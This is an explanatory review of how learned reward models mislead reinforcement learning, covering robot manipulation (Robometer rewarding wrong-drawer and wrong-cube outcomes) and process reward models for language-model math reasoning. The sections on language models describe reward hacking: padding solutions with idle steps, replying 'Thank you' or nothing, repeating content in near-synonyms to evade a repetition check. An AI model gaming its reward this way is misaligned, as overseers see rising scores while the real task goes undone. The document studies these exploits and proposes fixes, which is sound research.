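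The policies behaved the same way on a real robot. Luo and colleagues built a matching cabinet and ran the starting policy and three trained policies per reward on a Franka arm without further training, with 120 attempts per condition. The starting policy succeeded in 10.8% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 8.3%. After training on the completion signal, these rates were 20.0% and 10.0%. After training on Robometer, they were 17.5% and 24.2%. The Robometer policies therefore opened the wrong drawer 14.2 points more often than the completion-signal policies, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25.

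### Which drawer does the instruction name?

Luo and colleagues scored the same videos again with different instructions to test whether Robometer's scores depend on the instruction at all, or on the task but not on which drawer is named. With "pick up the cup", the average scores fell to about 0.01, so the instruction does affect the score. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while attempts that opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. The scores therefore depend on the kind of task but largely not on the word that identifies the drawer. RoboReward-8B has the same fault. With "open the top drawer", it gave an average grade of 4.91 to attempts that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to attempts that opened the top one.

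This also means that subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer", to cancel whatever the two have in common, would not correct the error. With Robometer, the difference ranks most wrong-object failures above successes. Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on examples of the same action on another object in the scene, which are rare in current training data.

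### How accuracy and rising success hid the problem

An engineer would normally check whether the reward model separates successes from failures on recorded attempts, and whether the success rate rises during training. Robometer passes both checks on the drawer task. Wrong-object failures are only 17% of all failures, so its overall AUROC was 0.850 even though its AUROC against them was 0.539. If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

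Something similar happened on a second drawer layout, where the starting policy had already trained on learned rewards. Over about 21,000 attempts by that policy and others trained from it, the AUROC was 0.813 for all failures and 0.372 for wrong-object failures, which is worse than guessing. In 13 of the 16 attempts with the highest Robometer scores, the robot opened the wrong drawer.

The success rate rises even as wrong-object failures increase because most attempts by the starting policy achieve nothing, and training can turn these into either outcome. On the second layout, Luo and colleagues compared 2,560 pairs of attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. In 302 pairs, a failure that had not involved the wrong drawer became a success, and in another 189, such a failure became a wrong-object failure. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object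 failures became successes. The success rate reflected the policy's improvement at the task but not that it had become worse at choosing the drawer.

### How training reweights the outcomes

The reweighting formula for a KL penalty also predicts which outcomes will become more common. To derive it, suppose the starting policy produces each kind of attempt with share p₀, the reward model gives that kind a score r, and training may choose new shares p under a KL penalty of strength β. The quantity to maximise is

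Σ p × r − β × Σ p × ln(p / p₀)

The first sum is the average score and the second is the KL divergence, which is zero if the shares have not changed. Adding a little to the share of one kind of attempt changes the total at the rate

r − β ln(p / p₀) − β

At the maximum, this rate must be the same for every kind. If it were higher for one kind than for another, moving some share from the second to the first would raise the total. So r − β ln(p / p₀) is a constant, and solving for p gives

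p = p₀ × exp(r / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the new shares add up to 1. The ratio 1/β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. At 1/β = 0, nothing changes.

As 1/β rises from zero, the logarithm of each outcome's share initially changes at a rate equal to its score r minus the average score of all the starting policy's attempts. An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above that average, even if successes score higher. On the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the remaining failures. Wrong-object failures score far above 0.32, so they should become more common.

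The table shows the new shares, assuming for simplicity that all attempts with the same outcome get the same score. At 1/β = 1, for example, the weight for successes is 0.172 × exp(0.64) = 0.326, and the weights for the other two outcomes are 0.260 and 0.823. Dividing each weight by their total of 1.408 gives the new shares.

| Outcome | Score | Starting share | 1/β = 1 | 1/β = 2 | Measured after training |
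|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Success | 0.64 | 17.2% | 23% | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.61 | 14.1% | 18% | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 68.7% | 58% | 47% | 48% |

Luo and colleagues did this calculation more carefully, using each attempt's score and choosing 1/β so that the predicted rise in the average score matched the measured one. They predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over the eight runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2. The formula underestimates the wrong-object failures, probably because reweighting can only change how often existing behaviour occurs, whereas training also produces new behaviour. The formula also only approximates their training algorithm, which limits the size of each update and does not apply this exact penalty.

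The same formula helps explain why false credit can do more harm than missed credit. For example, suppose a policy succeeds in 10% of attempts, the correct scores are 1 for success and 0 for failure, and 1/β = 5. Training with correct scores raises the success rate to 94%. If the model misses half of the successes at random and scores them 0, the success rate still reaches 89%, because the other half provide enough signal. If the model instead scores the same number of failures 1 (5% of attempts), the success rate reaches only 64%, because training multiplies those failures by the same factor as the successes. Missed credit is no longer less harmful if it is systematic. A model that scores every success 0 leaves the success rate at 10%.

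### Predictions for a stacking task

In the drawer task, the right and wrong outcomes could both become more common as fewer attempts achieved nothing. Luo and colleagues designed a second task in which the two outcomes compete directly. The robot has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, and a second cube, the decoy, is either blue or nearly the same red. The starting policy mostly chooses a cube by position rather than colour, because half of its demonstrations stacked the target and half the decoy. If training makes the policy favour one position, it will stack the cube in that position more often.

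Robometer gives higher scores to stacks from the second of the two positions. With the target in the first position and a near-red decoy in the second, successes scored 0.55 on average and wrong-object stacks scored 0.67. Wrong-object stacks were therefore predicted, before training, to increase. Training on Robometer's scores raised them from 20% to 69%, whereas training on the simulator's success signal eliminated them.

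When the cubes changed places, the target's average score was 0.73 and the decoy's was 0.52, so the prediction reversed. Training on Robometer removed every wrong-object stack and raised the success rate to 88%. In the original arrangement, training with the same reward model and cubes had produced a policy that mostly chose the wrong object.

A third arrangement put the target back in the first position but trained the policy on both decoy colours. Robometer distinguishes the blue cube from the red target well, scoring blue stacks at only 0.12 to 0.17. The near-red cases alone should have pushed the policy towards the decoy. But the policy uses one choice of position for both colours, and Robometer's average score across both is higher for the target's position. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that wrong-object stacks would decrease for both decoy colours. They disappeared, and the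 success rate reached 84%.

### What happens under stronger optimisation

When 1/β is small, the average score of each kind of attempt determines how the policy changes. As 1/β grows, the exponential gives increasing weight to the few highest-scoring attempts. If those are mainly wrong-object failures, the policy eventually produces these failures in place of successes.

Luo and colleagues observed this in a simpler set-up, where the diffusion policy stayed fixed and training changed only the choice among 24 noise sequences. With so few options, training can lead to the highest-scoring one being chosen almost every time. In one drawer run, the starting policy had 12 successes and 8 wrong-object failures in 64 attempts. After training on Robometer, it had 4 successes and 54 wrong-object failures, while its average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79. Training on task completion instead produced 54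 successes and one wrong-object failure, so the policy could learn the task. In this case, the falling success rate would at least have alerted an engineer to the problem.

These smaller experiments also include LIV, an older model that scores how well an image matches a text. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in only 11 of the 29 combinations of training run and decoy colour. With Robometer and a near-red decoy, they increased in all five drawer runs and two of the five stacking runs, but they never increased with a blue decoy. With LIV, they increased in all four stacking runs with a blue decoy and in none with a near-red one. The mistakes a policy learns therefore depend on what its reward model confuses. The reweighting formula still ranked the settings well, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures across the 26 settings where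 Luo and colleagues could apply it.

### A check before training

Because the prediction uses only the starting policy's attempts, an engineer can make it before committing to a training run. Luo and colleagues propose four steps:

1. Run the starting policy on the test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
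4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the attempts they compete with.

The check takes between 120 and 512 attempts, and one training run takes 5,040. On a real robot, a person can label the check's videos by hand. The comparison is with all attempts for the drawer task and with successful stacks for stacking. The table gives the average scores and the share of wrong-object failures before and after training. Two of its rows use the re-rendered reward, which is a repaired version of Robometer.

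| Task and reward | Score of wrong-object failures | Score of competing attempts | Predicted increase | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | yes | 14% → 25% |
| Second drawer layout, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | yes | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered reward | 0.19 | 0.27 | no | 14% → 16% |
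| Stacking, target first | 0.67 | 0.55 | yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target second | 0.52 | 0.73 | no | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, both decoy colours | 0.45 | 0.67 | no | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target first, re-rendered reward | 0.01 | 0.55 | no | 20% → 0% |

All nine predictions were correct, and Luo and colleagues made all but those in the first and fourth rows before training. The check would also have given a warning on the real robot. In videos of the starting policy, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all attempts, although only 10 of the 120 attempts were wrong-object failures and 13 were successes.

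The hardest part of the check is deciding which attempts to include in the comparison. In the stacking arrangement with the target second, wrong-object stacks scored 0.52, and the average over all attempts was 0.34. An engineer who compared against all attempts, as in the drawer task, would have rejected a reward that worked very well. Choosing the right comparison required knowing that the policy selects cubes by position, which an engineer with a new task may not know. The check also covers only failures that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy already produces. If the robot first discovers a way to get false credit halfway through training, the attempts from before training won't include it.

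### Removing the false credit

Stopping training early results in fewer wrong-object failures but gives up most of the improvement in successes. On the second drawer layout, ten rounds of training on Robometer raised successes by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7. After 40 rounds, the increases were 8.4 and 3.8.

Luo and colleagues instead changed the images that the reward model sees. After each simulated attempt, they loaded the saved state for each of the eight frames, moved every object that the instruction does not name back to its original position, and rendered the frame again. Robometer then scored the edited frames. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, and the instruction did not name it, the edited frames show that drawer in its original position, as if nothing had happened. The average score fell from 0.61 to 0.19 for wrong-object failures, but only from 0.64 to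 0.61 for successes.

Policies trained on this re-rendered reward did about as well as policies trained on the completion signal. On the drawer task, the success rate rose by 14.1 points and the rate of wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, the success rate rose from 19% to 82%, and none of the 384 test attempts ended with the wrong cube on the block. On the real robot, the drawer policies succeeded in 18.3% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 10.8%.

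Two control experiments help to explain why the method works. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not fix the problem, so the improvement does not come from the second rendering. A cruder rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, reduced drawer successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts. The robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the original 88 successes, so the rule replaced false credit with systematic missed credit, removing almost all of the correct rewards.

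A different repair used a small success classifier trained on 384 drawer attempts with outcome labels from the simulator. On the second layout, multiplying Robometer's score by the classifier's probability of success raised successes by 15.5 points without increasing wrong-object failures. The classifier alone raised successes by 15.8 points, so including Robometer's score had no measurable benefit.

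The re-rendered reward needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that records every object's position. In such a simulator, a designer can often calculate the true reward directly, as Luo and colleagues did for their control runs. The method is therefore most useful for tasks where success is hard to define but the irrelevant objects are easy to list. It also corrects only the credit that comes from moving those objects. If a robot put the right bottle in the wrong basket, neither basket would have moved, and the edited frames would show the same mistake as the originals.

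## Do step-by-step rewards for language models fail in the same way?

A language model solving a mathematics problem also moves through a sequence of states. Each state is the question plus the text so far, and each action adds a step of reasoning. Software can usually check the final answer against a known one, which gives a reliable reward, but only at the end of the solution. A process reward model (PRM) gives an earlier signal by scoring each new step based on the question and all the steps so far.

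Most PRMs learn to predict whether a step is correct, not whether it makes progress. For PRM800K, a widely used data set, people marked the correctness of each step. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, labelled steps automatically. They had a language model finish the solution eight times from a given step and counted the step as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A sentence that only restates the question passes both tests, because it contains no mistake and leaves the problem as solvable as it was.

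The simplest way to train with these scores is to add them all to the reward for a correct final answer. Training then makes a step more likely if the rewards from that step onwards add up to more than a baseline, an estimate of the usual total.

### Padding the solution

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, this way and tested it on competition problems from the MATH benchmark. It solved 24.9% of them before training and 30.6% after training with a reward for correct answers only. When they added the PRM's scores to that reward, accuracy was 11.2% after one pass through the data and then fell further.

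One trained model began its reply to a question about a number sequence with "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98) and reached "Solve" (0.93) without calculating anything. It then continued with one-word steps, including "nothing" (0.13). Even this low score added to the reply's total reward, which was 146.42. A correct answer was worth 5 and each step at most 1, so the reply must have had more than 140 steps. Training included a KL penalty, which did not prevent the padding.

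Gao and colleagues tested a fixed penalty for each step as a repair, using solutions they had deliberately padded. The padded version could still get the higher total. Dividing the total by the solution's length had the same weakness. They proposed two other repairs.

Their Clip method subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets any positive result to zero:

reward = min(score − η, 0)

With η = 0.7, a step that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0 and a step that scores 0.6 gets −0.1, so adding steps can no longer raise the total reward.

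The Delta method subtracts the next step's score from the current step's score. The last step gets no process reward, and the step before it keeps its whole score. If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, their rewards are 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 0. For any step before the last, its reward plus all later rewards equals its own score, however many steps follow. For robots, the reward is instead the next score minus the current one, so a step gets credit for all later progress. Under Delta, a step gets credit only for its own score and the final answer.

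With both repairs, accuracy rose to 31.4%. The PRM no longer lowered accuracy, but it added less than one percentage point to what rewarding correct answers alone achieved. Gao and colleagues also trained five other models, and across all six the repaired reward beat the answer-only reward on every measure but one.

### Judging a solution by its worst step

Engineers also use PRMs to choose among finished solutions, and they usually rate each solution by its lowest step score. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that training should use the same rule. Suppose one reply has ten idle steps that each score 0.6, and a correct solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The idle reply has the higher sum, 6.0 to 3.5, but the correct solution has the higher minimum, 0.8 to 0.6.

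Let rₜ be the score of step t in a reply of n steps. The usual sum-form return of that step is:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻ᵗrₙ

Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, replaces this with a min-form return. If w is the step with the lowest score, then:

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and Gₜ = 0 if t > w

Steps before the worst one get its score because they led to it, and later steps get 0. In the correct solution above, the first three steps each have a return of 0.8 and the fourth has a return of 0.

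Standard training software adds up rewards, so PURE approximates the minimum by reweighting the scores before the software adds them:

new rₜ = rₜ × exp(−rₜ/T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The sum runs over all steps j of the reply, and a small temperature T puts most of the weight on the lowest scores. With T = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used in training, the correct solution's new scores add up to 0.85 and the idle reply's add up to 0.6.

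The table shows how the two returns differ on a real training example. Steps 1 to 3 of the language model's response analyze the problem, and steps 4 to 9 attempt to solve it but contain mistakes. This PRM gives negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong. For illustration, T and γ are both 1, and there is no baseline.

| Step | PRM score | Sum-form return | Min-form return |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
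| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The sum form makes all three thinking steps more likely and all six solving steps less likely, including steps 4 and 6, which the PRM scored well. The min form makes every step less likely, as a penalty for a wrong final answer would, with the largest reduction at step 5, where the mistakes begin.

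### What PURE achieved

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K, and it had the best average F1 on a benchmark for finding the first mistake in a solution. They then trained three language models on about 8,000 problems, using verified final answers, PRM scores in min form, or PRM scores plus verified answers for a random tenth of the problems. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, over five sets of competition-level problems.

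| Language model | Before training | Verified answers | PRM scores | PRM scores and a tenth of the answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

(Cheng and colleagues give 49.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PRM scores alone, but the five results they list average 48.3.)

Runs with PRM scores needed only about 30% of the training steps to match the accuracy of runs with verified answers on one test set. The combined reward did best for all three models. Its largest gain, a five-point lead over verified answers on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is less reliable because nearly all of it comes from AMC23, a set of only 40 problems.

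With the sum form, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy had dropped to around 30%, well below the starting level. Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. A verified answer adds at most 1 to the reward, and a language model can gain as much on any problem by writing one or two more high-scoring steps.

With the min form, training on PRM scores alone stayed stable for much longer, but from step 270 the share of correct answers fell sharply while the PRM's rating of the replies kept rising. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied only on the PRM. Their accuracy figures come from the best saved version of each run, so the table does not show the decline. An engineer without verified answers would not know which version to keep.

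### Plans, single steps and empty replies

Cheng and colleagues observed three exploits. In one, the language model discusses the problem without solving it. When asked for the value of a trigonometric expression, it wrote seven steps that named useful identities but contained no calculations, and the last step proposed adding the results to get the final value. This exploit comes from the sum form, which rewards every safe remark. The min form removes the incentive because another safe remark cannot raise the minimum.

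In another exploit, the language model writes its whole solution as one very long step. A baseline that Cheng and colleagues tried caused this by subtracting the other replies' average reward per step at every step. Suppose the other replies each earn 0.8 over four steps, so the baseline is 0.2. A reply that earns 0.8 over eight steps then scores 0.8 − 8 × 0.2 = −0.8, while one that earns it in a single step scores 0.6. The software splits a reply into steps at blank lines, so the language model stopped leaving blank lines. One such reply drew a triangle with a side of 32 instead of 34 and got √545 for a length that should be 30. The PRM had no intermediate step to mark down. A baseline that does not depend on the number of steps removed this exploit.

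The min form does not prevent the third exploit, in which the language model replies with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A PRM scores each step from the question and the earlier text, without information about whether a solution will follow. A polite phrase contains no mistake and scores well. The minimum may even encourage such replies, since every further step can lower it. If "Thank you" scores 0.95, it scores higher than the correct solution, whose minimum is 0.8.

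Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable, but this may not be enough in general. With these scores, a correct solution would earn an average of 0.9 over all problems (0.8 + 0.1 × 1), which is less than the 0.95 for "Thank you". Training may have stayed stable because the language model never moved far enough towards empty replies to benefit from them.

Verified answers also have weaknesses. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the PRM's share of the combined reward for Qwen2.5-7B, long and very repetitive replies began to pass the answer check at step 361. The language model quickly learned to repeat itself, and training collapsed at step 365. Cheng and colleagues then gave these replies no reward, but the language model repeated the same content in near-synonyms, which their measure of repetition did not detect. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based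 LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a language model can also reach the correct answer through wrong reasoning. A check of the final answer cannot detect this, although a PRM might.

### Rewarding a change in the chance of success

All of these exploits depend on high scores for steps that bring the solution no closer. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, instead define the reward for a step as the change in the chance of reaching a correct answer. They estimate that chance with a second language model, the prover, which tries to finish the solution from before and after the step:

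progress = prover's success rate after the step − its success rate before the step

Restating the question brings a reply no closer to a solution, so that step gets zero reward. When the step rewards are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, as they do with differences between a robot's progress scores, and only the last score minus the first remains. A long reply therefore can't get more total reward than a short one that ends equally close to a solution.

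The prover has to differ from the language model in training. Standard algorithms already compare the chance of success before and after a step under the current policy, so adding the same quantity would give the same update as rewarding only the final answer. The prover also has to be neither too weak nor too strong, because if it almost never succeeds, or succeeds from anywhere, its success rate hardly changes from one step to the next.

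One way to build a prover is to let the starting model try K times and count a success if any attempt is correct. If the model succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose a good step raises p from 0.10 to 0.20. With K = 4, the prover's success rate rises from 0.34 to 0.59, so the step receives a reward of 0.25. With K = 32, the rate rises from 0.966 to 0.999, so the same step receives a reward of only 0.03.

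Setlur and colleagues trained a network to predict this progress and used its predictions alongside the outcome reward to train two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 11 percentage points for the smaller model and 15 for the larger, over seven points more than with outcome rewards alone, and training reached the outcome-only accuracy about six times faster. The original 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both, even though both soon outperformed it during training.

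They also tried rewarding a strong prover's success rate instead of the change in that rate, and the resulting policies only rephrased the question. If the prover solves a problem 95% of the time, ten restatements earn 9.5 in total, while four steps that solve the problem earn less than 4. This exploit could occur even if the estimated success rate were accurate.

### A progress score tied to the final check

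Researchers now use similar rewards to train agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by running commands on a computer. For *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) built 1,170 such tasks. In one, the agent has to turn six months of messy retail data into a clean database. The software that generates each task keeps a hidden copy of the correct result. After every turn, other code compares the agent's files with this copy and returns a progress score Φ from 0 to 1. This score is computed rather than learned, so the experiment tests how to use a progress score when its errors are small.

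Hu and colleagues give each stage of the task a weight and cap its credit at the lowest score among the stages it depends on, so a correct summary of a wrong sales table earns nothing. The score falls if the agent overwrites good work. They admitted a task to the collection only after 14 attempts to cheat on it had all scored zero.

The agent's total reward for a run is:

reward = 1 if the run passes the final check, plus 0.25 × final Φ

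A run that passes earns 1.25 and a run that fails earns at most 0.25, so no amount of partial progress can outweigh a pass. Potential-based shaping would set the final Φ to zero to leave the best policies unchanged. Hu and colleagues keep the final Φ because their training method compares several attempts at the same task, and the agent learns nothing if they all earn the same reward. If an agent passes 5% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail 66% of the time (0.95⁸). In a test of 192 attempts at the database task, none passed the final check, but progress differed within all 24 groups of eight.

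The guarantee applies to single runs and does not extend to averages over many runs. Suppose one policy passes 10% of the time and its failures end at Φ = 0.9, while another passes 20% of the time and its failures end at Φ = 0.1. Their average rewards are:

- 10% passes: 0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.9 ≈ 0.33
- 20% passes: 0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.27

Training would favour the policy that passes less often. Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen only if the two policies' pass rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. Many differences that matter on hard tasks are smaller than that.

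The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes another way to tie process rewards to the outcome. Posterior-GRPO, a method for code generation, gates the process reward by the result of running the program. This protects better against false credit. But if failed programs earn nothing for their reasoning, a group of programs that all fail will again provide no information.

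The evidence for Hu and colleagues' reward is favourable but limited. They tested a 9-billion-parameter model on 18 difficult tasks, with five attempts at each. Training on the final check alone left its average graded score unchanged at 0.25, and the trained model solved one task at least once. Training with the progress reward raised the average to 0.29, and the model solved two tasks at least once. A 27-billion-parameter model went from three solved tasks to five.

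They also trained the smaller model with the whole progress score as a reward at every turn. Its average score was again 0.29, but it solved only one task. Its runs were longer, and more of them hit the length limit before the agent submitted its work.

### How the exploits compare with those of robots

A language model that pads its solution to collect more step rewards is using the same exploit as an agent that holds a drawer half open to collect its score at every step. Hu and colleagues' longer runs also suggest this, although their agents were optimizing a nearly exact score.

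A model that thinks without solving the problem resembles a robot that stops before a risky final move. In the nine-step example, the three thinking steps earned a total of 2.71, and the attempt to solve the problem reduced it to 2.54. The single-step exploit resembles the way the drawer robot could avoid some of Robometer's step penalties by opening the wrong drawer.

Empty replies more closely resemble the wrong-drawer failures, because both receive undeserved credit. Changing how the scores are added up cannot correct this. The remedy is to check the outcome independently, which is much easier for a math problem with a known answer than for a robot that moves real objects.

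Language models also depart further from their starting behaviour. The drawer robots mostly did more of what they already did, so Luo and colleagues could predict the increase in wrong-drawer failures from attempts made before training. A language model that has learned to solve mathematics problems presumably almost never answers "Happy Birthday", so its earlier attempts would probably contain no such replies to score. However, an engineer with verified answers could see the language models' accuracy collapse, whereas the drawer robots' rising success rate hid the problem.

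## Does ranking accuracy predict how the trained policy will behave?

Engineers often use ranking accuracy to choose a reward model for training a robot or a language model. Ranking accuracy depends only on which of two outcomes gets the higher score, but training also depends on how much higher that score is.

### A perfect ranking with the wrong spacing

Suppose a robot has to shelve ten books and has time for only one of two plans. It can shelve five books one at a time, for a true outcome of 0.5. Or it can lift the whole stack at once, which shelves all ten books 60% of the time (an outcome of 1.0) and otherwise shelves two and leaves the rest on the floor (an outcome of 0.2).

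A progress model scores the outcomes 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 as 0.7, 0.95 and 1.0. The order is correct, so the ranking accuracy is 100%. But the plans compare differently:

| Plan | True value | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shelve five books | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Lift the whole stack | 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 | 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88 |

A policy trained on these scores does only half the task, with a regret of 0.18. Under the true values, lifting the stack is worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds (0.5 − 0.2)/(1.0 − 0.2) = 37.5%. Under the scores, that threshold is (0.95 − 0.7)/(1.0 − 0.7) = 83%. For any chance of success between the two thresholds, maximising the scores leads to the wrong plan, even though they rank the outcomes perfectly.

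Adding a constant to all scores, or multiplying them by the same positive number, leaves every such choice unchanged. Other changes can reverse some choices even if they preserve the order of the scores. TOPReward, for example, uses the logarithm of a probability. If the probabilities for the three outcomes were 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, taking logarithms would raise the threshold from 37.5% to 57%.

The spacing between scores doesn't matter when an engineer picks the best of several finished attempts. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. A policy in training, however, has to choose between actions with uncertain outcomes.

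### How closely accuracy tracks results

Fluri and colleagues proved that a reward model with a low average error can still produce high regret. Ranking accuracy is also an average over a fixed test set, so it could have the same weakness. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well ranking accuracy predicts the results of training. They fine-tuned ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on preference data with a different share of the labels flipped at random. Each reward model was used in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations.

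Wen and colleagues then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without a KL penalty. They measured the share of the possible improvement that each proxy achieved:

share = (true reward after optimising the proxy − true reward at the start) / (true reward after optimising the true reward − true reward at the start)

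The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, and found that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. Among the policies trained with PPO, the one from the most accurate proxy had an average reciprocal rank of 0.52 (first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5), so the most accurate proxy often did not produce the best policy.

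The experiment may overstate how well accuracy predicts the policy's behavior, because its ten reward models differ mainly in the amount of random label noise, which both lowers accuracy and harms training. The correlation that Lee and colleagues found for robots may be inflated for a similar reason. Neither experiment compares a model that misjudges a random tenth of attempts with one that always misjudges the same tenth.

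How well accuracy predicts the policy's behavior also depends on the test pairs. For best-of-n sampling, accuracy was most predictive when the pairs compared middling responses with poor ones. For PPO, which moves the policy further, it was most predictive when they compared the best responses with middling ones. Accuracy on a test set full of obvious failures is therefore a poor predictor of behavior late in training, when the policy no longer produces such failures.

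A test can also leave out the behaviour that a flawed reward encourages. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, compared rewards for two simulated tasks, one of which was to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They made flawed rewards by adding a small or a large bonus for an unrelated second goal. An existing measure of agreement on pairs of attempts gave the true reward and both flawed rewards a perfect 1.0, probably because each pair contained an expert attempt and a mediocre one at the same task, and all three rewards score the expert attempt higher.

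Wang, Ou and colleagues instead build a sequence of policies that improve from mediocre to expert, then check whether the reward ranks them in that order. On the key task, the true reward scored 0.98, the reward with a small bonus 0.64 and the one with a large bonus 0.48. They judged each reward's quality by how they had constructed it, not by the policies trained on it. They also warn that a high score is reassuring only for behaviour that the recorded attempts cover.

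### Scores that barely differ

A reward model can rank every output correctly and still give a policy very little to learn from. Razin and colleagues attribute this to low reward variance, which means the model gives similar scores to the outputs that the current policy produces.

Suppose the policy produces output y with probability π(y). In the simplest case, each output has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and π(y) is proportional to exp(logit). Policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, change the logits in the direction that raises the average score fastest. With exact calculation, the logit of y changes at the rate

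π(y) × (score of y − average score)

If all the likely outputs have nearly the same score, every such rate is close to zero. The sum of their squares is at most the reward variance, because π(y)² ≤ π(y). The policy therefore changes slowly when the variance is low, even if the scores rank the outputs perfectly.

For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore multiplies this lower bound by ten. They also prove, for policies with separate logits, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. Training is fast if the inaccurate model gives one good output a much higher score than all the others.

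Rescaling the scores does not always help. Suppose a robot trying to open a drawer almost always either misses the handle or opens the drawer halfway. A model might score these outcomes 0.50 and 0.52, and give scores near 0 and 1 only to outcomes the robot almost never reaches. Its scores already span the full range, so rescaling them to that range would barely widen the gap between the two common outcomes.

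Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B, using a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They compared ArmoRM with proxies trained on its preferences and with a compressed version of its own scores, with the same order but smaller differences. All rewards were on a common scale. The table shows four of these rewards, with accuracy measured on the starting policy's outputs.

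| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Proxy trained on the policy's own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy trained on other models' outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy did better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from proxies levelled off sooner than the gains from the true reward, and the true reward sometimes fell.

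After one pass, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The average of the two had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The comparison covers only a few reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly, so the negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is harmful.

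High variance is not enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest gains in its own score. It did not produce the largest gains in true reward, because it was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between language models, so a single leaderboard cannot show which one is best for every policy.

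### How a middling outcome can trap a policy

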